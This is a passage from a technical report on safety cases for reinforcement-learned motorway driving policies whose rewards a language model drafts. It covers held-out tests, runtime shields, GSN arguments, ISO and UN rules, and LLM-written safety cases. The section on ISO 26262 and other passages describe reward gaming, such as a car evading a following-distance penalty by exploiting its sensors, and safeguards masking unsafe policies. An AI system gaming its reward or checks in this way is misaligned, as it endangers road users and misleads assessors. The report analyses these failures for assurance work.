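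Fatal crashes are too rare for road testing before release to show that the policy meets a fatality target. Topan and colleagues give a target of no more than one fatality in 10 to 100 million hours. To show even one in 10 million, the team needs 30 million hours without a death, which would take the example fleet of 20 cars about 410 years. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles come to only about 8 million hours at an assumed average of 40 km/h, and they were spread across many software versions.

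Simulation can supply the distance if the simulated drives resemble the customers' drives. According to Sisask and colleagues, Gigaflow drove more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents, which matches the distance in the calculation above. But the other cars were also part of the self-play, so the figure is weak evidence of how the policy would perform among human drivers. The team can also measure a more frequent event, such as a dangerous conflict at a junction. In an example from Topan and colleagues, it takes 60,000 error-free hours to support a claim of one serious conflict per 20,000 hours. The team can limit the simulation to the junctions in those hours, because the rest of the driving does not affect the claim.

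A policy may also meet its overall limit even if nearly all its collisions involve people standing next to broken-down cars. Topan and colleagues call this risk transfer and expect developers to check how failures are distributed as well as how many there are.

### Selection among candidates

The confidence figure applies to one policy that the team chose before the test. A generation loop produces many, such as the 80 in REvolve. Suppose all 80 policies are unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

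1 − 0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 98%

On average, four of the 80 would pass. The team could then present one of those four, and its test results would look sound if the team did not disclose the other 79.

Having some safe candidates helps, though less than one might expect. Suppose that 8 of the 80 policies crash only once per 10 million kilometres, the other 72 crash once per million, and each policy drives three million simulated kilometres. About six of the safe policies and about four of the unsafe ones will pass. A policy picked at random from those that passed has a nearly 40% chance of being unsafe.

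Real candidates are not independent, because one language model wrote the rewards and all the policies faced the same scenarios. This correlation can make it less likely that any unsafe candidate passes by luck. It can also make gaps in testing more serious, since every policy that follows other vehicles too closely in rain will pass if no test includes rain.

The remedy is a held-out test. People outside the reward team prepare a separate set of scenarios and keep it from the developers and the language model, so the generation loop uses only the development scenarios. Once the team has selected and frozen a policy, it runs the held-out set once. An unsafe policy then has a 5% chance of passing, however many candidates the team tried before it. This test needs three million crash-free kilometres. Without it, each of the 80 policies would need about 7.4 million, or roughly 590 million in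 total, to keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%.

The held-out scenarios become less useful as they are reused, because any scenario that prompts a change to the reward becomes a development scenario. Even if a team never looks at the scenarios, submitting five unsafe policies in turn gives a 23% chance that at least one passes, assuming each has an independent 5% chance. The generation record should therefore include every run of the held-out tests and its result.

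Wei and colleagues use a small version of this idea in training. They repair a failed drive by returning to an earlier moment and retrying from there in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. They pick the best successful retry and run it again with new random numbers. If it fails the second time, they discard all the retries from that search. The second run filters out lucky successes, but it uses the same scenario, so it does not replace testing on new ones.

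A held-out test also does not correct for a poor measure. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that a planner called DrivoR outscored a variant, Gigapixel-DrivoR, on the hardest tier of tests, and attributes this to a less safe driving style. Across all the tests, DrivoR's average collision speed was 5.27 metres per second, against 1.95 for the variant. A team that selected on the hardest-tier score would have picked the planner with the higher average collision speed.

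### Runtime safeguards

A manufacturer can supplement the policy with a runtime safeguard, a separate, simpler function in the vehicle that checks or overrides the policy's actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes several forms. A shield blocks or changes an unsafe action before the vehicle carries it out. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, such as "change lane left", the shield can remove unsafe ones. If the policy outputs a number, such as a braking force, the shield can move it to the nearest safe value. A recovery policy takes over when the vehicle is about to enter a dangerous state. A simpler fallback planner might only be able to slow down, stay in the lane and stop.

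A safety envelope is a set of rules about distances and speeds that the car must not violate. The best-known example in driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) from Mobileye, a supplier of driver assistance systems. RSS does not predict what other drivers will do. It assumes the worst behaviour within stated limits and derives the distance that would still be safe. A simplified constructed rule of this kind is

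d = vt + v²/2b − v²/2B

where v is the speed of both vehicles, t the car's reaction time, b its own braking and B the hardest braking expected from the vehicle ahead. At 100 km/h with a reaction time of half a second, plausible values for a dry road (b = 7 m/s², B = 8 m/s²) give 21 metres. On a wet road, where the car manages only 4 m/s² and the vehicle ahead may have better tyres and reach 6 m/s², the rule gives 46 metres, a gap of about 1.7 seconds.

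The safeguard's reliability therefore depends on its parameters. If its engineers use the dry-road values everywhere, it will accept a one-second gap in the rain, which is the same omission as in the motorway reward. Mobileye's stated goal for RSS is that the car never causes an accident, but achieving this depends on whether the assumptions about other drivers hold and whether the sensors detect those drivers.

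The benefit of a safeguard is easy to calculate if its errors are independent of the policy's. Suppose that once per 1,000 km, the policy requests an action that would cause a crash if the car carried it out.

| Safeguard misses | Resulting crash rate |
|---|---|
| 1 dangerous request in 1,000 | One per million km |
| 1 dangerous request in 100 | One per 100,000 km |

The safeguard's miss rate has to be measured on the dangerous requests that this policy makes. Suppose nine in ten of them occur in dry weather, where the safeguard misses 1 in 1,000, and the rest occur in heavy rain, where spray blinds the sensors of both systems and the safeguard misses 1 in 10. The overall miss rate is then about 1 in 92. If the policy makes one dangerous request per 1,000 kilometres, a team that measured the safeguard only in dry weather would claim one crash per million kilometres, when the actual rate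 would be about one per 92,000.

Mobileye uses the same multiplication for its sensors. One subsystem uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar, a laser sensor. The company multiplies each subsystem's chance of missing a critical object to estimate the chance that both miss it. Different sensors make the errors more independent, but some causes, such as an unusual object or severe weather, may affect both.

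Showing with 95% confidence that the safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests takes about 3,000 such requests without a miss. At one dangerous request per 1,000 km, the car would need to drive three million kilometres, so the safeguard does not reduce road testing by itself. Engineers can feed the safeguard dangerous requests much faster in simulation. They should take these requests from drives of the current policy with the safeguard switched off, because invented ones may be easier to catch.

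### When a safeguard hides a poor reward

A safeguard that works well can hide a bad policy. Suppose a change to the constructed reward raises the rate of dangerous requests from one per 1,000 km to one per 100 km. If the safeguard misses 1 in 1,000 of these requests, the crash rate rises to one per 100,000 km. A road test of 30,000 km would still have a 74% chance of finishing without a crash. Interventions during the test would rise from about 30 to about 300, so the team should log every intervention and set a limit on their rate.

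An agent trained with a shield may not learn to avoid danger on its own. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in a small grid world, where an agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 1 for slipping into lava. With a shield, the agent earned a high reward early and slipped only a few times. Without one, it reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping throughout training. The paper presents it as an advantage that a shielded agent does not have to learn to avoid danger by trial and error. For a safety case, this is also a warning, because an agent that has not learned to avoid danger may be dangerous if the shield fails.

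*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes earlier reports that a policy trained without information about its safety filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. However, the paper proves that a policy can train in a filtered environment without this information and eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits. The proof covers the policy and filter together, so it does not show that the policy is safe on its own.

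Training with a faulty shield is riskier. According to *RECREG* (2026), if the shield wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the policy may get stuck proposing actions that are dangerous but earn a high reward. This would undermine the independence assumption, because training would have steered the policy's dangerous requests towards the cases the safeguard misses. *RECREG* counters the problem by changing how the policy learns from unsafe actions. The motorway team can check for it by comparing the safeguard's miss rate on the policy's requests with its miss rate on requests from other sources.

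The team should test the policy without its safeguard to see what the reward and training produced, and with the safeguard to see the behavior other road users will face. The safeguard also needs hazard analysis and tests for unnecessary braking.

### Industrial practice in 2025 and 2026

Several companies describe combining learned driving with separate checks, though they publish few figures on how often the checks fail. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the company trains its driving software, the Driver, with reinforcement learning in simulation. A second system, the Critic, looks for poor driving, and a separate layer in the car checks the Driver's planned paths. In August 2026, Waymo described this layer as an AI-based system that tests every path against physical limits and traffic law. The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so it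 is not a simple rule-based envelope.

Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic all derive from one large model, which also supplies signals for checking the paths, so an error in that model could appear in all of them. Waymo nevertheless presents the Critic as protection against a Driver that would be "grading its own homework". The layer that checks the paths was in place by December 2025, but in May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove into closed motorway lanes, so the layer either did not check for such closures or failed to detect them.

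Waymo releases new software only after determining through its safety process that there is no unreasonable risk. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the hierarchy that makes this decision, which includes a steering committee and a safety board that compare the remaining risk with targets set in advance.

Mobileye trains its driving policy by self-play on maps of real roads, as *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) explains. The company generates billions of simulated driving hours overnight and adds rare, dangerous situations at high density. Formal safety layers govern safety-critical control, and a slower vision-language model advises the planner without steering the car. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation* describes a further arrangement of a primary system, a guardian and a fallback, which fails only if at least two subsystems go wrong.

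AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports that Einride, which operates driverless lorries without a cab, combines machine-learned navigation with a deterministic safety check. A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same input, which makes it easier to test than a learned one. NVIDIA's tools include AlpaGym for reinforcement learning and AlpaSim for closed-loop simulation. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has assessed NVIDIA's safety planning and test strategy for a driverless system against ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, but this assessment does not show that the finished system is safe.

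These companies do not say in the documents how they write their reward functions or whether language models are involved. Their practice supports using separate safeguards with learned policies in general, but it provides no track record for policies trained on machine-written rewards.

### Retesting after a reward change

Suppose the motorway team adds a term that rewards a two-second gap on wet roads and trains policy version 2.4. The new policy leaves more room in the rain, and other drivers cut into the larger gaps more often. Version 2.4 may therefore brake or change lanes more often than version 2.3.

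Strictly speaking, version 2.4 starts with no test kilometres. The team may argue that its policy is similar enough to version 2.3's for some of the old evidence to count. If the assessor accepts each old kilometre as a quarter of a new one, the three million from version 2.3 count as 750,000, and version 2.4 needs another 2.25 million without a crash. The team has to justify that fraction by comparing how the two policies behave, because similar reward functions don't reliably produce similar policies.

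Such a comparison works best when both policies drive the same scenarios with the same random numbers, because fewer of the differences then come from chance. Wei and colleagues compare driving styles this way. The team can also compare how often the safeguard intervenes. If version 2.3 caused 100 interventions in 100,000 simulated kilometres and version 2.4 causes 160, something has probably become worse. The team can see this long before either policy has driven far enough to compare crashes.

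The scenario catalogue, the track measurements and the checks of the simulator's physics remain valid because they do not depend on the reward. The safeguard's code is unchanged, but its miss rate needs to be measured again because version 2.4 makes different dangerous requests.

Testing continues after the cars are sold. Topan and colleagues use data from customers' cars to check whether the assumptions about roads, weather and failure rates were right. A large fleet soon drives further than any test programme, so its data can show that a policy crashes once per 500,000 km when the team had claimed once per million. Customers and other road users will have borne the extra risk by the time the team finds this out.

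## Writing the safety argument

The motorway team now has a reviewed reward function, a tested policy and a runtime safeguard, and it has to explain to the assessor why the car is safe enough. It can make a reward argument, claiming that the reward function expresses the safety requirements and that training passed them on to the policy. Alternatively, it can make a behaviour argument, in which it treats the policy as untrusted, whatever its reward, and relies on tests and the safeguard. The behaviour argument is stronger, because the team would need the same tests to support the reward argument.

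### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most popular notation for diagrams of safety arguments. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, defines it in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A goal (G) is a claim. A strategy (S) explains how lower goals support a higher one, and a solution (Sn) points to evidence. Context (C) defines the terms in a goal. An assumption (A) is a statement that the argument relies on without supporting it.

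*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump whose top goal is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Three context boxes define the pump, "adequately safe" and "routine use". Without these definitions, a developer and an assessor could agree on the goal but interpret it differently.

The two trees below are constructed. Indentation replaces the arrows of a GSN diagram.

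### The reward argument

```
G1  The car is acceptably safe on its approved motorways
    C1  Acceptably safe: fewer than one crash per million km
    C2  Approved motorways: 100 km/h limit, dry or wet
    S1  Argue from hazards to reward, and from reward to policy
        G2  The safety requirements cover the hazards
            Sn1  Hazard analysis and its independent review
        G3  The reward function expresses the requirements
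            A1   The recorded drives include every listed hazard
            Sn2  Trace table, risk arithmetic, ranking of drives
        G4  Training passes the reward's priorities to the policy
            A2   The simulator behaves like the road
            Sn3  Training log, returns of ten retrained policies
```

The second draft of the motorway reward fails at G3 because it ranks the wet-road trips wrongly. The team could fix this by adding a reward term, and G4 would then be the weakest part of the argument.

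The natural evidence for G4 is a high return, but a policy can have a high return and still crash too often. Under the second draft, a crash halfway through a trip costs 1,180 points compared with a flawless trip, which returns 360. If a policy's average return is ε points below the maximum and each crash costs L points, the only guarantee is

crashes per trip ≤ ε / L

A policy whose average reward is within 1% (3.6 points) of the maximum of 360 could crash on about 1 trip in 330, or once per 3,300 km. To guarantee fewer than one crash per million kilometres, its average would have to be within 0.012 points of the maximum.

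With a larger penalty, the average return can show whether a policy meets the target, but only if the team measures it accurately. If a collision subtracts 36 million points, any policy with an average return above zero meets the target. A policy that crashes on 1 trip in 10,000 has a true average of about −3,240, yet it has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 test trips without a crash. If those trips are otherwise flawless, the measured average is 360. To measure the return accurately, the team has to drive enough trips to count the crashes, which already tests the policy directly.

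Other findings would defeat G4. A policy retrained with a new random seed might follow the vehicle ahead too closely, or the simulated car might brake better than the real one. Better analysis of the reward function cannot rule out either possibility.

### The behaviour argument

```
G1  The car is acceptably safe on its approved motorways
    C1, C2  As in the reward argument
    S1  Argue over the tested policy and its safeguard
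        A1  The simulated drives resemble the road
        G2  The safety requirements cover the hazards
            Sn1  Hazard analysis and its independent review
        G3  The policy makes fewer than one dangerous request
            per 1,000 km
            C3   Policy version 2.4, frozen before the test
            Sn2  Held-out drives with the safeguard switched off
        G4  The safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 2,000 of them
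            Sn3  Replays of this policy's own dangerous requests
        G5  The safeguard itself causes fewer than one crash
            per two million km
            Sn4  Tests for unnecessary braking
```

Together, G3 and G4 allow fewer than one crash per two million kilometres. G5 separately allows the same rate, so the total stays below one crash per million kilometres. The safeguard is then mainly responsible for meeting the ASIL D requirement to brake for slower traffic, and engineers can develop it with conventional methods if it is simple enough.

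G4 fails if the safeguard cannot detect a whole class of danger. For example, a safeguard that checks only the distance ahead will miss every request to pass too close to a car on the hard shoulder. If these make up 1 in 100 dangerous requests, the miss rate will be at least 1%, which is 20 times the limit. The team would then have to extend the safeguard or show that the policy almost never makes such requests.

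A1 is the weakest part of the argument, because all the test evidence comes from one simulator. Suppose drivers meet deep standing water once per 500,000 km, neither the policy nor the safeguard can handle it, and the simulator does not include it. The water alone would cause two crashes per million kilometres. The simulated tests would not reveal this, and a road test of 100,000 km would have an 82% chance of not encountering any deep standing water.

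A monitor for unfamiliar situations could reduce this risk. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) train several policies for the same task and compare their choices. The policies tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations, and this disagreement can trigger a backup. They may also disagree in familiar situations where two actions are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right. To correct for this, the method finds the most similar familiar situation and subtracts the disagreement there from the current disagreement.

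Eilers and colleagues developed the method in a simple grid world. They add that a monitor supports a safety case only if it detects the unfamiliar situations that raise the risk, early enough for the system to reach a safe state. It would also not protect against a bad reward. If the motorway team trained ten policies with the same time-gap term, all ten might keep a one-second gap in the rain, and the monitor would detect no disagreement among them.

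A team can base the behaviour argument on published work. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) published argument templates for autonomous systems, including one for a safety monitor around a machine-learning element. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli proposed an early high-level argument in GSN, which according to Imrie and colleagues emphasises fail-safe transitions and continuous monitoring.

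### The reward function's smaller role

The reward function does not appear in the behaviour argument, but the team can still use the analysis of it. Hawkins separates risk arguments from confidence arguments. A risk argument may contain only claims about the system and its parts that have a direct role in causing or preventing a hazard. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust a particular step or piece of evidence, and engineers attach it to the main argument tree at a marked point. Developers who mix the two often produce a large, rambling document in which the reader loses sight of the risks.

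By this rule, the reward review belongs in a confidence argument, because the reward function is not part of the car. The team could attach it to Sn2, the held-out drives. The review gives some reason to believe that the tests covered the right situations, since each flaw found in the reward led to a test scenario.

A problem found in the reward review should add to the evidence the team must provide, but a clean review does not reduce the required test distance. For example, if a reviewer finds that the reward favours short gaps in rain, the team must show that the tested policy does not follow too closely in rain. Changing the reward also invalidates C3, because it produces a new policy version.

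### AMLAS and its adaptation to reinforcement learning

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the assurance work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) provides an argument pattern for each stage. Each pattern is a reusable tree with gaps to fill with a project's details. Developers repeat earlier stages when verification fails.

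Imrie and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning. In their version, engineers write the reward function during the learning stage and record it in the development log. Candidate policies may have different reward functions, and developers choose between the policies by testing them against the safety requirements. Imrie and colleagues advise teams to assume that the reward provides minimal information about overall behaviour. The reward therefore has roughly the same role in their adaptation as in the behaviour argument.

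Their delivery vehicle, for example, has to reach its goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of trips, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and collide on no more than 10% of trips.

| Test of the delivery vehicle | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trips | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification team, 500 random trips | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
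| Verification team, 250 trips starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random tests but failed when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommend revisiting the training and test plans. An average above 20 means that some trips must have broken the limit on unsafe zones. Some trips could also have broken it where the average was near 16, although Imrie and colleagues treat the requirement as satisfied there. The 57.6% result is weaker evidence of failure, because a shortfall of that size in 250 trips could be due to chance.

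The paper also shows how an error in a printed formula could undermine the reward argument. Its reward formula subtracts a collision term of −10, which would add 10 points for every collision. The formal checks also mistakenly swap the state numbers for a collision and for reaching the goal. The vehicle's low collision rate suggests that the actual code was correct. But if a safety case relied on the printed formula as evidence for G3, an assessor would have to conclude that training had rewarded crashes, although the behaviour argument would be unaffected.

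### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, is an American standard for safety cases of vehicles that drive without human supervision. The current third edition added driverless lorries to the standard's scope, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

UL 4600 sets criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe how to structure it. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that the assessor must be independent but may work for the same company as the developers. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical substance. The team's assessment is important for a machine-written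 reward, because a case can be complete and traceable even if the reward contains a badly chosen penalty.

The standard's scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes the effects of biased or incorrect training data and inaccurate simulation models. A faulty reward function would fit with these, although this is an inference. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a team cannot dismiss a hazard just because it is missing from the standard.

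*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) proposes combining UL 4600 with ISO 5083, which covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving. The combination would give the motorway team a structure for the whole vehicle, with the policy as one part.

The motorway team can borrow a general structure from the clause on assurance arguments in ISO/PAS 8800, but it has to write its own goals about rewards and training. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification to a network that detects objects, not to a learned driving policy.

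### Assurance 2.0 and defeaters

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 partly because they had seen conventional safety cases work poorly for systems driven by machine learning. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks developers to search actively for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. Developers can also write a countercase, which is an argument that the system is unsafe.

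A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. For example, a crash in the held-out test would rebut the claim that the policy never crashes. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, even if the claim is true. For example, discovering that developers had seen the held-out scenarios would undercut the test result.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the possible responses. The team can defeat the defeater, mitigate it by changing the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt. For the motorway project, the list might include:

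| Constructed defeater | Goal or assumption | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A short gap on a wet road outscores a safe one | Reward argument, G3 | Mitigate with a new reward term |
| A high return is compatible with frequent crashes | Reward argument, G4 | No answer without testing for crashes |
| Heavy spray blinds the safeguard's sensors | Behaviour argument, G4 | Mitigate by excluding heavy rain from the approved conditions |
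| The simulator lacks some dangerous situation | Behaviour argument, A1 | Accept as a residual doubt and monitor the cars after release |

Assurance 2.0 also favours deductive steps, in which the higher claim must be true if all the lower claims are. The behaviour argument can take this form because the permitted crash rates can be added together. In the reward argument, a deductive G4 would need a premise such as "every policy with a high return is safe", which the earlier arithmetic showed to be false.

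The method does not settle how much doubt is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that practitioners have to propose their own thresholds. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case, as *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports. BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for vehicles, gives an example of the problem, in which rough guesses such as "about 60%" and "about 75%" can produce a confidence figure of 78.73662772635%. However, a team needs numbers to calculate which guess matters most.

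### A published case for a learned driving policy

Complete public safety cases for reinforcement-learned components are rare. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, York University, 2024) presents one for the Quanser QCar, a small model car for laboratories. The policy has to drive the car across a four-way junction without traffic lights, while up to three other cars go straight ahead, cautiously or aggressively, at up to 1.5 metres per second.

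Sivakumar began with a hazard analysis under ISO 26262, which produced two safety goals, preventing collisions and preventing unintended acceleration. The case's top claim is that the policy satisfies its safety requirements in this environment. Its requirements include avoiding collisions with a success rate of at least 96% and performing as expected in every situation the car may meet in its operating environment. The evidence is simulation and hardware results from the paper that introduced the policy, including results from four scenarios with different mixtures of cautious and aggressive cars.

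This evidence is not enough to support the claims. Four scenarios cannot cover every situation at a junction with 12 possible paths, and a 96% success rate allows one collision in 25 crossings. The same simulation results also serve as evidence for two claims, that the requirements are valid and that the car meets them, but a car can meet a requirement that is too weak.

The policy already existed when Sivakumar wrote the case, so the case uses only the scoping, requirements and deployment stages of AMLAS. It contains three arguments and ten artefacts (documents such as requirements and test results). The reward function is not among the artefacts, so the case is a behaviour argument, but it lacks a runtime safeguard and an independent verification stage. It is a useful worked example of the format, and it shows how easily a team can complete a diagram with evidence collected for another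 purpose.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. A team that has to show a car is safe has a reason to stop looking for evidence once the argument diagram is complete. Hawkins summarises two related criticisms, that teams write the safety case after finishing the design and treat it as paperwork.

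These faults can have serious consequences. After a British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case "missed the key dangers". He concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the people who prepared the safety case had used proper skill and care. Both sides of the dispute can cite this finding, because Haddon-Cave condemned that safety case but assumed that a good one would have prevented the loss.

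Other critics blame the notation. BlackBerry QNX cites some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) leads to confirmation bias, since the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tests whether the notation influences an argument's structure, and cites research suggesting that an unbiased case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists further objections, including that safety cases depend on a strong regulatory culture and handle uncertainty poorly.

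Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, deny that teams always leave them until the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hawkins argues that the remedy is a better process rather than a new notation. In his method, developers look for challenges after each level of the argument and deal with them before continuing. An independent review follows, and the team updates the case when the system or its operation changes. The current GSN standard also includes symbols for challenges, so a diagram can show a defeater beside the goal it challenges.

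These replies are sensible, but there is little evidence of how well they work. Habli and colleagues note that the effectiveness of safety cases is also largely untested. The reward argument seems especially vulnerable, because somebody who looks for a reward term to match each safety requirement will usually find one. The motorway team could ask an engineer outside the project to write a countercase with the top goal "The car follows too closely in rain". That engineer would first look for the wet-road pair of drives, which the author of G3 has no reason to look for.

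### Safety cases written by a language model

A language model can now draft both the reward function and the safety case. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang, at York University in Toronto, tested safety case drafting on one component of Apollo, an open-source driving system. The component predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move.

Odu and colleagues first wrote a safety case by hand. They identified hazards by adding the guide word "wrongly" to each of five functions, derived four safety goals, and filled in patterns from the same three AMLAS stages that Sivakumar used. Two co-authors reviewed the draft against nine criteria, such as clarity and the presence of defeaters. The finished case had 38 elements, including 15 goals and 5 pieces of evidence.

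They then asked GPT-4o to recreate the case in two experiments of five runs each. In one, the model received the argument pattern, information from the human authors' artefacts, an explanation of GSN, formatting rules and an example from another system. In the other, it received only a short request.

| Average over five runs | With pattern and artefacts | With a short request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the human case | 0.39 | 0.01 |
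| BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.21 |

Odu and colleagues conclude that people and language models could write safety cases together, but the scores support only the claim that GPT-4o could reproduce much of a human case when its prompt contained much of the material. The scores do not measure whether the case is true. In the motorway project, "The policy keeps a two-second gap on wet roads" and "The policy keeps a one-second gap on wet roads" would score as very similar.

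The human case also contains doubtful claims. It requires an average prediction error of one millimetre, which is implausibly small for the future position of a pedestrian. It also assumes that the component shows no erroneous behaviour, and therefore leaves the error log out of the deployment argument. Odu and colleagues acknowledge that Apollo's developers had not reviewed the case. A model that copied these faults would score better than one that corrected them, because the score measures similarity to the human case. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably write a more convincing case, but a high similarity score would still not show that its claims were true.

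The problem becomes worse if one model writes both the reward and the safety case, because the same misreading in both would make the argument seem to confirm the design. The motorway team can test for uncritical drafting by giving the model two sets of results, one real and one in which the policy fails the wet-road tests. If the model writes that the car is acceptably safe both times, its draft is useful only for organising the evidence.

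A language model is more useful for writing the countercase, where engineers can test each objection. People should write the top goal, the acceptance criterion and the assumptions themselves, before the model sees any evidence. A named engineer should then check every solution in the diagram against the original test record, including the policy version and test conditions.

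## Where certification rules fall short for learned driving behaviour

Once the motorway team has written its safety case, an assessor checks it against ISO 26262 and an approval authority checks it against vehicle law. ISO 26262 assumes that people wrote the software, and several assumptions that follow from this don't hold for a trained policy. New UN rules largely avoid the problem by regulating behaviour and company processes, but an authority may be able to apply them without looking at the reward function.

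### What ISO 26262 assumes about software

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki searched the first edition of the standard for rules that do not suit learned software. They included reinforcement learning, whereas Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 study focused on supervised learning.

The standard assumes a complete specification against which engineers can verify each design step. A training set cannot replace the specification because it contains only some of the situations the car will meet. Training is not verification either, since it only fits the network to those examples. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness because it explores only some of the possible behaviours. A reward function does not provide a complete specification either, because it scores actions without requiring any of them.

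Salay and colleagues would accept learned software for functions that engineers cannot fully specify, such as recognising a pedestrian. They would still use partial rules, such as a maximum pedestrian height of nine feet. For functions that engineers can fully specify, the standard could require conventional programming. Safe following distance arguably belongs in this second group, because a short formula can define it. By this reasoning, the motorway car needs a programmed safeguard for following distance even if its policy performs well in tests.

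The standard is also written for software units that people can read. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in it, 34 of them for units, and found that about 40% of those 34 cannot be applied to a trained model. One of these inapplicable techniques forbids using the same variable name more than once. Engineers would have to adapt others, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers follow the code step by step.

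Other methods measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. In ordinary software, low coverage can reveal an untested branch, such as code that runs only in rain. A typical neural network performs the same kinds of calculation for every input, so one dry trip can execute practically all of its code, and full coverage would not show whether the tests had included rain.

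ISO 26262 expects engineers to build software from small units with distinct functions. End-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data into driving commands, conflict most with this expectation. Even if researchers find distinct functions inside such a network, retraining can rearrange them. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend that the standard allow machine learning only within individual components. The constructed policy nominally meets this condition because other software measures the speed, time gap and lane position, but it is still a single network that decides about speed, distance and lane changes together.

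Salay and colleagues are less concerned about reward functions. They describe a car that breaks the law to arrive sooner, and another that avoids a penalty for driving too close by exploiting weaknesses in its sensors so that it cannot detect the distance. They argue that engineers can trace such behaviour to a fault, so the existing rules of ISO 26262 apply. This is convincing for a coding error, but a badly chosen penalty that was implemented as designed fits better under ISO 21448, which was still in preparation in 2017.

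A bad reward can concentrate errors in particular conditions. For example, the motorway time-gap term may do little harm on dry roads but affect nearly every wet trip, which an average error rate would hide. This is a problem for the argument that the usual failure analysis still works because a fault in learned software can only raise its error rate.

### What later standards have repaired

Several of these gaps are now smaller. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to cover some kinds of harm that occur without a malfunction, and ISO 21448 now covers many such cases. They also asked for rules on the machine-learning life cycle. ISO/PAS 8800 provides these, but offers little on reinforcement learning. Both documents put more emphasis on data and driving scenarios and less on code coverage, though neither makes a network readable.

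BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* adds guidance on design, testing and monitoring for level 3 and level 4 systems. It exempts systems already in operation or development when it was published.

Other recommendations remain open. Salay and colleagues proposed stating each required technique by its intent, so that the rule about variable names would become a requirement to use accepted methods for making software clear. This change would suit a revision of ISO 26262 itself, and the consultancy Omnex does not expect the third edition until 2028. Salay and colleagues also advised against end-to-end systems, but regulators are now discussing how to approve them.

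### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving that share a technical foundation. UN Regulation No. 185 uses type approval, which means an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is a template for a broader group of countries, including the United States and China. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, countries that apply the UN regulation recognise each other's approvals, while each country decides for itself whether and how to implement the GTR.

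Regulation No. 185 is still in its objection period, which ends in January 2027. A country can also accept the regulation but notify the United Nations that it will not apply it from the first day.

Both texts cover systems at level 3 and above, which perform the whole driving task within their operational design domain, so the constructed motorway car would fall under them. The description of duties below is based on published summaries and on comments on the January 2026 draft of the GTR.

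| Area | Duty of the manufacturer | Role of the authority or assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Manage risks, responsibilities and suppliers throughout the vehicle's life | Audit the system |
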